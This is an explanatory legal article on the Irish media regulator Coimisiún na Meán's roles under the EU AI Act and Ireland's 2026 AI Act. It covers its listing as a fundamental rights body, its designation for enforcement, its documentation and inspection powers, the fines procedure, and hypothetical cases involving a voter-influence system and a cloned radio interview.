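# Coimisiún na Meán's role under the EU AI Act in Ireland

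## The regulator and the parts of the AI Act that concern it

Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media and online safety regulator, has two roles under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. In October 2024 the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment listed it among nine Irish bodies that protect fundamental rights, and the Act lets such bodies obtain documentation about AI systems. In September 2025 the government also announced it as one of 15 national authorities that enforce the Act's rules on companies and public bodies.

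### What Coimisiún na Meán already does

The Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, provided for Coimisiún na Meán ("Media Commission") in the Online Safety and Media Regulation Act 2022. The regulator began work in March 2023, according to its *Information for students*, and replaced the Broadcasting Authority of Ireland. Its work now extends well beyond radio and television.

Broadcasting is still a large part of the job. Coimisiún na Meán licenses commercial and community stations, keeps a register of video-on-demand services and takes complaints about the content of both. It also funds programmes and journalism. *€6.2 milliún bronnta chun tacú le hábhar scannáin, teilifíse agus raidió ardcháilíochta* (Molloy, 2026) announced funding for 84 film, television and radio projects in English and Irish, and in August 2026 the regulator reported a further €4.4 million for public-interest journalism.

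Coimisiún na Meán works with three sets of rules for online services. Its Online Safety Code applies to the video-sharing platforms based in Ireland, which are YouTube, TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, Tumblr, Pinterest, LinkedIn, Udemy and X. An EU regulation on terrorist content applies to hosting services. The EU's Digital Services Act governs how online services handle illegal content, advertising and user complaints. It covers platforms of all sizes and puts the heaviest duties on those with more than 45 million users in the EU.

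All three deal with content and with the services that carry it. Platforms have no duty to remove disinformation, so a false but lawful video can stay online, and reporting it probably won't get it removed unless it breaks the platform's own terms. If the video was made with AI, the AI Act applies to the system that produced it and the organisation that used that system.

Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the authority that leads on the Digital Services Act there, and Ireland's own Digital Services Act 2024 gave that role to Coimisiún na Meán. The role involves more work in Ireland than in countries where few platforms have their headquarters, because a platform answers chiefly to the coordinator of the country where it has its main EU establishment. Ireland is that country for Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and the Google and Bing search engines. If a user in Lisbon complains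 about Instagram, for example, the Portuguese coordinator can pass the complaint to Coimisiún na Meán. The European Commission alone supervises the duty of the largest services to assess and reduce the systemic risks they create, and it can open its own cases against them on other points.

The AI Act divides supervision differently. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of any AI system that is, or forms part of, a very large platform or search engine. This covers the company that provides the system and any company in the same group that uses it. The AI Office therefore supervises a chatbot inside Instagram, for example. National authorities still supervise unrelated organisations that use a platform company's AI tool.

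Coimisiún na Meán retains some role. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Union uses the risk assessments that platforms already produce under the Digital Services Act as the starting point for judging the AI built into those platforms. It also expects the AI Office to coordinate with the authorities that enforce the Digital Services Act, which in Ireland means Coimisiún na Meán. However, authorities may use information from one regime to enforce the other only if the company agrees. A preamble guides interpretation but is not binding on its own. If the courts follow this one, much of what Coimisiún na Meán learns as Digital Services Coordinator will be hard to use in an AI Act case.

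### How the Act sorts AI

The AI Act sets duties according to what a system does and who is handling it. The most important roles are provider and deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A company that sells voice-cloning software is a provider, and a radio station that makes a trailer with it is a deployer. Someone who uses it to clone a friend's voice for a birthday joke is neither, because that use is personal.

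Article 5 prohibits some uses of AI, such as manipulating people into harmful decisions. The clearest media example is the "nudification" app, which turns an ordinary photograph of a person, such as a newsreader, into a realistic nude without their consent. The Omnibus added these apps to Article 5, along with tools that generate child sexual abuse material.

The Act allows high-risk systems, but their providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, that make a system high-risk, so a broadcaster that uses AI to sift job applications would normally be the deployer of a high-risk system. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, but the provider must document its assessment before releasing the system, and a national authority can ask to see it.

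Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as toys and medical devices. The high-risk rules cover AI that is such a product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment. Media products will rarely qualify. The Omnibus excluded AI that only assists the user or adds convenience, unless its failure would endanger health or safety, so voice control in a television appears to be excluded.

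The transparency duties in Article 50 are the part of the AI Act closest to a media regulator's ordinary work. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine. A channel that broadcasts a deepfake, meaning AI-made material that passes for a real person or event, must disclose that the material is artificial. Article 50(2) separately requires the provider of the AI tool to mark the tool's output in a machine-readable form so that software can detect it.

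The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which developers build into particular systems. A newsroom's tool for summarising court judgments might run on one. Only the Commission enforces these rules. Since the Omnibus, it alone also supervises most systems that a model's developer, or another company in the developer's group, builds on that model. If an independent Irish firm built the newsroom tool on another company's model, supervision of the tool would stay in Ireland.

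The Act imposes very few duties for most other AI. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the European Union softened this rule in 2026, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Four kinds of public body

A market surveillance authority investigates AI systems and enforces the Act. The term comes from product-safety law. The AI Act defines it by reference to the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which lets authorities demand documents, inspect premises and have unsafe goods withdrawn. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under AI Act*, a country that missed the deadline risked a formal infringement procedure.

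Notifying authorities deal with AI systems only indirectly, by approving and monitoring the organisations that test high-risk systems before release. The Act calls these organisations conformity assessment bodies. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve such outside testing, so this arrangement will seldom affect the media.

Both kinds count as a "national competent authority", the term the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2025) used for its list of 15, so the term alone does not show which job a body has. Coimisiún na Meán appears to be a market surveillance authority. Mondaq's *Ireland Publishes Blueprint for National AI Enforcement*, a legal commentary on the draft Irish legislation, places it in that group, responsible for AI in audiovisual media services.

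A country with several market surveillance authorities also needs a single point of contact, which Euronews (2025) describes as the main liaison with the public, other EU countries and EU-level bodies. In Ireland this is the AI Office of Ireland, or Oifig IS na hÉireann, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*. It is separate from the Commission's AI Office. If an Irish authority has solid grounds to suspect a breach by a system the Commission supervises, it can send a reasoned request through the contact point. The Commission's AI Office must then say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why.

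An Article 77 body protects fundamental rights under EU law and may obtain information and documentation created or kept under the AI Act when it needs them for its own mandate. Since the Omnibus, it sends its request to the relevant market surveillance authority, which must get the material from the provider or deployer if necessary. Article 77 does not empower the body to fine anyone or take a system off the market. A regulator that is both an Article 77 body and a market surveillance authority could make such requests in some cases and answer them in others.

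### When the rules apply

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its rules to follow in stages. The EU later moved several of the dates, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the Act was due to apply, and left this timetable:

| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original Article 5 prohibitions and the duty on AI literacy |
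| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 transparency duties, including marking by newly released systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking by generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026; the new bans on AI tools for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
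| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products under the laws in Annex I |

The AI Act's new Article 111(4) gives providers four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to comply with the marking duty if their systems were on the market before 2 August 2026. The preamble explains that these providers needed time to adapt without disrupting the market. The amended Article 113, which sets the starting dates, does not delay the duty for anyone else. McCann FitzGerald, however, describe the duty as postponed to 2 December 2026, with no limit on which systems benefit. Under the Act, the provider of an image generator launched in June 2026 had until December to start marking its pictures, while the provider of one launched in September had to mark them from the first day. The duty now binds both, but the difference would still matter in a case about a system released that autumn.

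A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Union applies this exemption by type and model, so once one unit is lawfully on sale, later units of the same design are also exempt. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could stay on sale unaltered for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. For systems meant for public authorities, however, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

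EU regulations apply directly in every member state, so the duties of providers and deployers were already part of Irish law, as Lynch and Davis (2026) explained to members of the Oireachtas in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*. The Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026) adds the means of enforcing them, including powers for authorised officers and a procedure for fines. Apart from two paragraphs of one definition, the Irish Act came into operation on 31 July 2026 under the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026). The AI Act's original prohibitions had by then applied for almost eighteen months. Until December 2027, the Irish authorities' enforcement work under the AI Act will mostly concern those prohibitions and the transparency duties.

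## The 2024 listing as a fundamental rights body

On 31 October 2024 Dara Calleary, then a Minister of State, published a list of nine Irish public bodies that protect fundamental rights. The AI Act gave every member state until 2 November 2024 to do this, and it was Ireland's first obligation under the Act. Besides Coimisiún na Meán, Calleary listed:

- An Coimisiún Toghcháin, the electoral commission
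- the Data Protection Commission
- the Environmental Protection Agency
- the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman
- the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC)
- the Ombudsman, who handles complaints about public services
- the Ombudsman for Children
- the Ombudsman for the Defence Forces

The Environmental Protection Agency is on the list because the AI Act relies on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which covers environmental protection as well as democracy and the rule of law. In the Department of Enterprise's *Minister Calleary announces key milestone in the implementation of the EU regulation*, the government promised the nine bodies extra powers for their existing work where AI puts rights at high risk, such as access to the documentation that developers and deployers must keep. The listing would not give the bodies new obligations or tasks, or make them competent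 authorities. The government has since added Coimisiún na Meán and the Data Protection Commission to the list of competent authorities as well, through separate decisions.

### What a listed body can ask for

The powers come from Article 77 and were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI changed the article six days earlier, so the original version never applied. That version still matters because the Oireachtas drafted Ireland's 2026 Act around it.

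| | Original text (2024) | Text since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that a request for documents can concern | High-risk systems in Annex III | No limit to Annex III |
| Material | Documentation created or maintained under the AI Act | Information or documentation created or maintained under the AI Act |
| Route | No recipient named; the body had to inform the market surveillance authority | The body asks the market surveillance authority |
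| Format | Accessible language and format | Accessible language, machine-readable and electronic |
| Cooperation | No general duty in Article 77 | The body and the authority must assist each other |

The most useful documentation is the technical file that the provider of a high-risk system must keep. It describes what the system is for, how the provider built and tested it, and what data went into it.

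A body can get this material only if access is "necessary for effectively fulfilling their mandates within the limits of their jurisdiction". Coimisiún na Meán could not, for example, use Article 77 to look into a hospital's triage software. Article 77 does not specify who decides what is necessary. The market surveillance authority will probably decide first, because it now receives the request and has to grant access.

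The Omnibus's biggest change is that a fundamental rights body must now request a company's documents through the market surveillance authority. Under the original text, the body could have asked the company directly and told the authority that it had done so. Companies now have fewer regulators to answer, and the authority may already hold the documents. However, the body depends on another regulator's priorities, and the only time limit is "without undue delay".

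The Omnibus does not change a body's powers under other laws, so Coimisiún na Meán can still demand information directly from a platform where the Digital Services Act or Irish law allows it.

A request about a chatbot inside Instagram would presumably go to the Commission's AI Office, since that office supervises AI built into very large platforms.

If the documents do not show whether someone has broken EU law on fundamental rights, the body can ask the authority to organise technical testing, but must give reasons. According to the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the authority must then arrange the tests within a reasonable time and involve the body closely. This part of Article 77 still covers only high-risk systems.

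The body must also keep what it receives confidential. Article 78 protects trade secrets and source code, and requires authorities to ask only for data they strictly need and to delete it afterwards. Coimisiún na Meán could not simply publish a company's technical file to support a public warning. Section 54 of the 2026 Act makes it an offence for anyone involved in applying the AI Act to break these rules without a reasonable excuse. Lynch and Davis, writing about the Bill, gave the maximum penalty as a €50,000 fine and five years in prison.

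### No power to fine or withdraw

Some early coverage overstated the role of the nine bodies. The Law Society Gazette's headline, *Nine bodies to supervise EU's AI Act* (2024), was misleading, although the article correctly described their power to obtain documents. The law firm William Fry went further in *Ireland Designates Nine Authorities to Safeguard Fundamental Rights*, telling businesses that the authorities could impose fines and, in severe cases, restrict or suspend AI systems.

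Article 77 gives them neither power, and Coimisiún na Meán's own enforcement powers come from its other role.

A listed body can still influence an authority's decisions under Articles 79 and 82, although the authority makes them. If an authority evaluates a system and finds a risk to fundamental rights, Article 79 requires it to inform the relevant listed bodies and cooperate fully with them. The company must also cooperate with those bodies. Under Article 82, the authority must consult the relevant listed body before concluding that a high-risk system complies with the AI Act but still endangers people's rights. If it reaches that conclusion, it must require the company to remove the risk.

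### How the 2026 Act treats the nine

Section 53 of the 2026 Act names the same nine bodies and calls each a "relevant fundamental rights public body". The Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment can add others by regulation.

The President signed the Act on 21 July 2026, after the EU had adopted the Omnibus but before the Omnibus took effect. Parts of the Act are already out of date. Section 53 still describes the bodies by reference to Annex III. Section 59 still requires a body making a request to inform the market surveillance authority, which is redundant now that the authority receives the request itself. Neither should matter much, because an EU regulation prevails over a conflicting Irish statute.

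The rules on testing could cause more trouble. Under Article 77, the authority "shall organise" the tests after a reasoned request. Under section 59, the authority considers the request, informs the body of what it proposes to do, and must organise tests only where it has itself proposed that they are required. An authority with few technical staff could rely on section 59 to refuse a request that Article 77 seems to oblige it to accept. Coimisiún na Meán would have a good argument that the EU text takes precedence, but it might have to make that argument in court.

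The Oireachtas also provided for the nine bodies to receive information without requesting it. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Section 57 requires the authority that receives such a report to inform the relevant bodies, so Coimisiún na Meán might learn of a problem before it suspected one.

Under section 63, a market surveillance authority can make a cooperation agreement with one of the nine listed bodies, but does not have to. The agreement must let each side share information that the other needs for its work on the AI Act, and let one side stand back while the other deals with a matter. The parties must publish the agreement. At least one party must be a market surveillance authority, so the Ombudsman for Children and the electoral commission could not use section 63 to make an agreement with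 each other.

Section 45 requires the AI Office of Ireland to set up a cooperation forum, but only for competent authorities. Coimisiún na Meán and the Data Protection Commission qualify, but the other seven listed fundamental rights bodies have no right to attend.

### A request about a voter-influence system

Annex III includes AI systems intended to influence how people vote. Suppose Ireland holds a referendum in 2029 and a campaign group buys one from an independent Irish software company, which first released it in 2028. The system makes a different short video for each type of voter, and the videos run as advertisements on a video-sharing platform. Coimisiún na Meán receives complaints that people from one ethnic minority keep seeing videos that discourage them from voting.

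Coimisiún na Meán first needs a link to its own mandate. In this case, the link is the Digital Services Act's ban on platforms targeting advertisements by profiling people on sensitive data such as ethnic origin. The right to non-discrimination is also at stake. The case for access would be weaker if people complained only that the videos were false.

The request would go to the market surveillance authority for election systems, which appears to be the Data Protection Commission. Coimisiún na Meán could ask for:

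- the technical file, including the description of the data and any tests for bias
- the instructions that the software company gave the campaign group
- the logs that the system produced during the campaign
- the company's written assessment, if it had decided that the system was exempt from the high-risk rules

The Data Protection Commission would supply what it had and get the rest from the software company or the campaign group. The file might show that the system never used ethnic origin directly, but it could still have used something closely related, such as a person's neighbourhood or first language. Coimisiún na Meán could then ask for tests with invented voters who differ only in those details, to see whether the videos change.

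Coimisiún na Meán would have to leave the AI Act case itself to the Data Protection Commission, which would decide whether the system broke the Act and whether to order changes or take it off the market. Section 58 of the 2026 Act also lets market surveillance authorities demand training data and, under stricter conditions, source code. A company that refuses commits an offence. Article 77 gives Coimisiún na Meán no equivalent power.

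Coimisiún na Meán could investigate the platform under the Digital Services Act, but it is less clear whether it could use the software company's file to do so. Article 77 exists so that bodies can use such material for their own mandates, but the preamble to the Omnibus makes sharing it depend on the company's agreement. A court would probably give the article more weight.

### What the power can yield before December 2027

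If the referendum took place in spring 2027 instead, the same request would probably produce very little. Providers of Annex III systems do not have to keep a technical file until 2 December 2027. Article 77 covers only material created or maintained under the AI Act, so if the company had written nothing, the Data Protection Commission would have nothing to collect. Some companies will have started their files early, but they could argue that voluntary documents fall outside Article 77. A request for testing has a similar problem, because the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk start to apply on the same date.

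For now, the power is more useful for the rules that already apply. Coimisiún na Meán could ask an authority for its information on a suspected case of prohibited manipulation, or on an image generator that fails to mark its output. In 2024 William Fry expected the regulator to concentrate on deepfakes, misinformation and the labelling of AI-generated media. The original Article 77 was poorly suited to that work because most deepfake tools are not in Annex III, but the Omnibus removed that obstacle. However, the transparency rules require much less documentation than the high-risk rules, so a request may produce little beyond the authority's own records.

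Some of the gap will last beyond December 2027 because systems already on the market are exempt. A campaign could use an older voter-influence tool in the European and local elections of June 2029, and there might still be no technical file to request.

The public may also find it hard to tell how the power is used. Neither Article 77 nor Part 4 of the 2026 Act requires a body to publish its requests, and the confidentiality rules cover whatever it receives.

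### Resources and overlap

Two of the nine bodies raised concerns while the Irish legislation was still in draft. The Ombudsman for Children's Office (OCO) included a separate section on strengthening and resourcing the fundamental rights bodies in its submission to a parliamentary committee, *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026). IHREC, the human rights commission, worried in its *Observations on the General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill* that the drive to attract technology companies would come at the expense of fundamental rights. It appeared before the same committee in May 2026, and its *Commission raises concerns over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI legislation* (2026) records its objections to the planned system of oversight.

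IHREC also wrote to the government about the Article 77 role. In *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment on EU Interpretative Note*, its director, Deirdre Malone, urged Ireland to reject any "broad dismantling" of rights protections in digital policy. In another letter, *Letter to the Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment*, she said that the chief commissioner had asked Minister Niamh Smyth for a meeting that would cover IHREC's work as an Article 77 body, and that IHREC was still waiting for an answer.

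The concern about resources is reasonable. The AI Act requires member states to give their competent authorities adequate money, staff and technical means, as Lynch and Davis explain, but Article 77 contains no such guarantee for the bodies it covers. In 2024 the Department of Enterprise said the listing brought no new tasks, which suggests that the nine bodies needed no new staff. That was a fair description of the original Article 77, but the Omnibus has since added a duty to cooperate with and assist market surveillance authorities. The nine will also need staff who can understand technical files.

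Coimisiún na Meán is better placed than most of the other listed bodies because it is also a competent authority. The guarantee of resources therefore covers it, and the AI Office of Ireland has to help it find technical and legal expertise. An ombudsman's office with only the Article 77 role has neither the guarantee nor this help.

The nine mandates also overlap. In the referendum example, the electoral commission and IHREC would have grounds to ask for the same file as Coimisiún na Meán, and Article 77 does not designate a lead body. The Omnibus may help, because all three requests would go to the same authority, which could answer them together.

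## The designation as an enforcement authority

The government needed more than a year and several legal instruments to give Coimisiún na Meán its enforcement role, whereas the regulator got its fundamental rights role from a single published list. When the new Irish enforcement system started on 31 July 2026, the regulator still could not seek a fine under it.

### From announcement to legal effect

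On 4 March 2025 the government chose a distributed model, in which existing regulators enforce the AI Act in their own fields and a central body coordinates them. It named eight authorities, including the Central Bank, the Data Protection Commission and the Health and Safety Authority, but not Coimisiún na Meán (Lynch and Davis). The government said it would choose more authorities and a lead regulator later.

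The government agreed to add five more on 22 July 2025, a date given in Mondaq's *Irish Government Publishes General Scheme of AI Bill* (2026). Three days later Peter Burke, the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, signed S.I. 366 of 2025, a statutory instrument (secondary legislation that a minister can make without a new Act). Its text, published in the Irish Statute Book as *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025* (2025), does not mention Coimisiún na Meán. Most of it assigns regulators to the product-safety laws in Annex I. The rest mainly assigns AI in financial services to the Central Bank and AI in sensitive public functions, such as policing, to the Data Protection Commission.

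On 16 September 2025 Burke "confirmed the designation" of 15 competent authorities in the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Ireland leads the way in EU AI regulation* (2025). Coimisiún na Meán was on the list, and Euronews reported it as a designated authority the next day. But S.I. 366 covered only ten of the 15. The other five were:

- Coimisiún na Meán
- the Commission for Regulation of Utilities
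- the Health Service Executive
- the National Transport Authority
- the Workplace Relations Commission

These are almost certainly the five the government had agreed to add in July. On 23 June 2026, Lynch and Davis still described the five as "being designated" through an amendment to S.I. 366. Coimisiún na Meán was therefore an enforcement authority in government policy but not in law for at least nine months after the announcement. The delay probably made little practical difference, because even the authorities named in S.I. 366 had to wait for the inspection powers and fines procedure in the 2026 Act.

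The amendment is S.I. 405 of 2026. Institute of Directors Ireland's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, dates the change to after the 2026 Act came into operation on 31 July. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's official summary, *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), says that S.I. 405 designates further market surveillance authorities but does not name them. The 2026 Act is better evidence that Coimisiún na Meán is one, because section 78 lists it among the "relevant market surveillance authorities", a term that covers only bodies designated under S.I. 366.

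The wording of the designation determines where Coimisiún na Meán's inspectors can use most of their powers. Under the 2026 Act, most of an inspector's powers concern "relevant AI products", meaning those for which the regulations designate that inspector's own authority. If the regulations give Coimisiún na Meán a narrow field, its staff cannot use these powers outside it, even when a case appears to concern the media.

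### The AI Office of Ireland

The Oireachtas passed the 2026 Act quickly. The government published a General Scheme, an outline of a planned Bill, in February 2026, and the enterprise committee held four days of hearings between February and May. The Bill, with 139 sections, followed in June. Niamh Smyth, the Minister of State responsible for AI, opened the main Dáil debate and called the Bill essential to protecting citizens while supporting innovation, according to The Anglo-Celt's *Government introduces AI Bill* (2026). The committee had still not published its report on the General Scheme the day before that debate was due. The President signed the Act about a month later.

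The hurry was largely due to the government's promise to set up the AI Office of Ireland by 2 August. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Establishment Day) Order 2026* (2026) set 31 July as the office's first day. Paul Byrne is its first chief executive.

The Office's main job is to encourage the regulators to apply the AI Act consistently. It helps them share information, supports joint investigations and gives them access to technical and legal experts. It must also keep a register of prohibited practices and serious incidents in Ireland. The Office promotes AI innovation too, and it can set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test AI systems under supervision.

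The Office has no power to make Coimisiún na Meán open or drop a case, though authorities must send it copies of certain reports, such as notifications of serious incidents. William Fry's *Irish AI Office Loses Market Surveillance Role* (2026) accurately describes the Office's leverage as "coordinative, advisory, and reputational". The Institute of Directors Ireland overstates the Office's position when it calls it the effective "AI regulator" of Ireland and describes the other authorities as reporting directly to it.

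The Office has a board of seven. The Minister must normally appoint members from candidates recommended by the Public Appointments Service, but could choose the first board and the first chief executive without that step. The Minister also controls the Office's budget and must approve its staff numbers, both with the consent of the Minister for Public Expenditure.

The human rights commission, IHREC, told the enterprise committee in May that the General Scheme risked creating an "insufficiently independent" oversight system (Irish Legal News, *Concerns raised over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI law*, 2026). The Act partly addresses this concern by limiting the Minister's power to direct the Office. Under section 11, the Minister can direct the Office in writing to follow government policy on AI, and must lay the direction before the Oireachtas. A direction cannot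 concern the coordination of regulators, information sharing, joint investigations, access to expertise or the procedure for fines. A direction can concern the promotion of innovation and, apparently, the register and the sandboxes. The Office must also have regard to government policy in all its work, which is a weaker duty but has no exceptions. Section 11 does not let the Minister direct Coimisiún na Meán.

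The Office's own status raises a more technical problem. The General Scheme would have made it both the single point of contact and a market surveillance authority, although one with no sector to supervise. The Bill and the 2026 Act kept only the contact role. As William Fry pointed out, Article 70(2) of the AI Act requires the single point of contact to be a market surveillance authority. The Minister previously held both roles under S.I. 366, which seems to have met this requirement, but section 42 of the 2026 Act ended that arrangement.

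The Minister could solve the problem by regulation, and S.I. 405 may have done so if the Office is among the bodies it designates. If not, Ireland is in breach of Article 70(2) and the European Commission could bring infringement proceedings. Coimisiún na Meán's own powers do not depend on the Office's status, but its requests to the European Commission go through the contact point, so it has an interest in that role being legally secure.

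### A complaint about a cloned voice

Suppose that in 2027 a producer at a local radio station uses voice-cloning software to fake an interview with a county councillor, and the station broadcasts it without telling listeners. This would breach the duty in Article 50 to disclose deepfakes. The example assumes that Coimisiún na Meán is responsible for such cases.

Anyone can complain to the AI Office or to a market surveillance authority. If a listener complains to the Office, it makes an initial assessment and can pass the complaint to Coimisiún na Meán, but it must tell the listener if it does. The listener might instead complain to the Data Protection Commission, since a person's voice can be personal data, and that regulator could also pass the complaint on. An authority can dismiss a complaint that is trivial, frivolous or in bad faith, or take no further action. Section 61 sets no deadline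 for these steps and no limit on transfers, so a complaint that no regulator wants to handle could be passed between several of them.

Coimisiún na Meán's authorised officers could then enter the station, using reasonable force if necessary, and copy the recording and the production files. They could require staff to hand over passwords and answer questions. If the producer kept files at home, the officers would need the occupier's consent or a warrant from the District Court. Anyone who obstructs them risks a fine of up to €250,000 and five years in prison.

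If the officers suspect a breach, they can serve a contravention notice. The notice might require the station to broadcast a correction and label the podcast version. The station would have 14 working days to appeal to the District Court, and the notice could not take effect before that period ended. Officers can serve these notices for suspected breaches of Article 50 or of the main duties on high-risk systems.

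A prohibition notice is for more serious cases, where someone has breached Article 5 or an AI product endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. It can order a company to stop supplying a product and can take effect as soon as the company receives it. The company has seven working days to appeal, and an appeal does not suspend the notice unless the court agrees. An officer who found an Irish company selling a "nudification" app would probably use this power. Ignoring either kind of notice without a reasonable excuse is a crime, with a maximum penalty of six months in prison and a class A fine (at most €5,000).

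Larger penalties need a separate procedure:

1. The officer sends the station a notice of suspected non-compliance, with the grounds, and considers its reply.
2. With the authority's consent, the officer refers the case to the AI Office, which assigns an independent adjudicator.
3. The adjudicator gives the station at least 30 working days for written submissions, and can hold a hearing if the parties dispute the facts.
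4. The adjudicator decides, on the balance of probabilities, whether the station broke the AI Act, and sets the fine.
5. The authority has 14 working days to adopt the finding, or to decline if it is not satisfied that there was a breach.
6. The station has 28 working days to appeal to the High Court. If it does not appeal, the authority must ask the same court to confirm the decision.

A fine has no effect until the High Court confirms it. If there is no appeal, the court accepts the adjudicator's findings of fact and must confirm the decision unless it contains a fundamental legal error or the fine is plainly excessive. This process is slow, but it prevents the people who investigate a company from also deciding its punishment.

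The AI Act sets most of the ceilings. For companies, the maximum is either a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices under Article 5 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Most other duties, including transparency under Article 50 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover |
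| Any of these breaches by an Irish public body | €1 million |

The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower for a small or medium-sized one. A local station with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €60,000 for the cloned interview.

### The missing power to seek fines

On 31 July 2026 Coimisiún na Meán could not have taken the case beyond the notices. Only an "applicable market surveillance authority" can refer a case to an adjudicator. Section 78 lists 11 of them, including Coimisiún na Meán in paragraph (a) and the Data Protection Commission in paragraph (e). The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment left out those two paragraphs when it brought the rest of the Act into operation.

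So on that date Coimisiún na Meán could, within its field, investigate the station, serve it a notice and prosecute it for ignoring the notice. But if the station obeyed, it would pay nothing for the original breach. The Central Bank and the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission are not on the section 78 list either, but the Act gives each of them its own procedure for AI fines, which it does not do for Coimisiún na Meán or the Data Protection Commission.

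The department's summary of the order gives no reason. A missing designation cannot be the whole explanation, because the Data Protection Commission had been a market surveillance authority since July 2025. Both regulators already have fining procedures under other laws, so the government may want to adapt those instead. It could also bring the two paragraphs into operation with another order, without a vote in the Oireachtas.

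In February 2026, Coimisiún na Meán's executive chair, Jeremy Godfrey, told the Oireachtas committee on AI that stronger laws against the misuse of AI tools should be considered. The Law Society of Ireland's *CnaM calls for stronger laws on AI images* (2026) reports that he was particularly concerned about intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. Breaches of the AI Act's new ban on tools for making such material carry the highest fines in the Act. Under the powers in force on 31 July, however, Coimisiún na Meán could order a company to withdraw such a tool but could not start the process of fining it.

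### The case for sector regulators, and the objections

The government defends the distributed model by arguing that new regulatory work should go to bodies that already have the relevant remit and expertise. This is persuasive for a radio station, which already answers to Coimisiún na Meán, because a new AI agency would have to learn how a newsroom works.

Spain has created a dedicated agency, AESIA, which is both a market surveillance authority and the single point of contact. A single agency can concentrate scarce technical staff, and people know where to complain. But it still needs advice from specialists in medicine, transport or the media. One critic of the Irish plan, a witness at an Oireachtas committee hearing, agreed that it made sense to draw on existing regulators' knowledge of product safety and fundamental rights, but thought the arrangements needed refining, according to a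 transcript from VideoParlament.

The main weakness is that many cases fall under more than one regulator. If a broadcaster used AI to sift job applications, the Workplace Relations Commission and the Data Protection Commission could both have an interest, and the broadcaster might reasonably contact Coimisiún na Meán first. William Fry advised companies to expect contact with several authorities, and expected the rules on complaints and cooperation to determine which one leads. Those rules depend heavily on goodwill, because authorities can transfer complaints, sign cooperation agreements and meet in the AI Office's forum, but the Act does not provide for anyone to settle a disagreement between them. Letting the Office choose the lead authority would solve much of this and keep the distributed model.

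Funding may be the harder problem. The General Scheme proposed a levy to fund the new work, but the government dropped the levy from the Bill. The 2026 Act provides for grants to the AI Office but has no equivalent provision for the sector regulators, and it sets no minimum number of inspectors. The EU AI Act requires Ireland to give its authorities adequate resources, so the money will presumably have to come from general taxation or the regulators' existing income.

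An authority that seeks a fine must pay the adjudicator a daily rate for every working day from the assignment of the case to the decision. Because the company has at least 30 working days to make its submissions, a contested case will usually mean more than six weeks of fees. Each side pays its own costs in the adjudication, and any fine goes to the Exchequer. A regulator would therefore lose money even on a successful case, and one with a small budget might well prefer to serve a contravention notice without seeking a fine.

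## Which AI systems may fall to Coimisiún na Meán

Coimisiún na Meán's enforcement role probably covers AI that broadcasters, on-demand services and online platforms use. In those sectors, the government planned to have it enforce the transparency duties in Article 50 and some of the prohibitions in Article 5, but not the rules for any of the high-risk uses in Annex III. The EU has since given the European Commission sole charge of AI in the largest platforms, which removes many of the cases people might expect an Irish media regulator to handle.

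### What the official texts assign

The government's explanatory notes to the General Scheme list online platforms, audiovisual media services and sound broadcasting (radio) as Coimisiún na Meán's field. The notes use the Digital Services Act's definition of an online platform, which covers any service that stores material for its users and makes it available to the public. An Irish discussion forum or second-hand marketplace would therefore be included. *Key Points from the General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (King, Vasile and Green, 2026) includes all three categories, but some law firms describe the field too narrowly, as AI in audiovisual media services.

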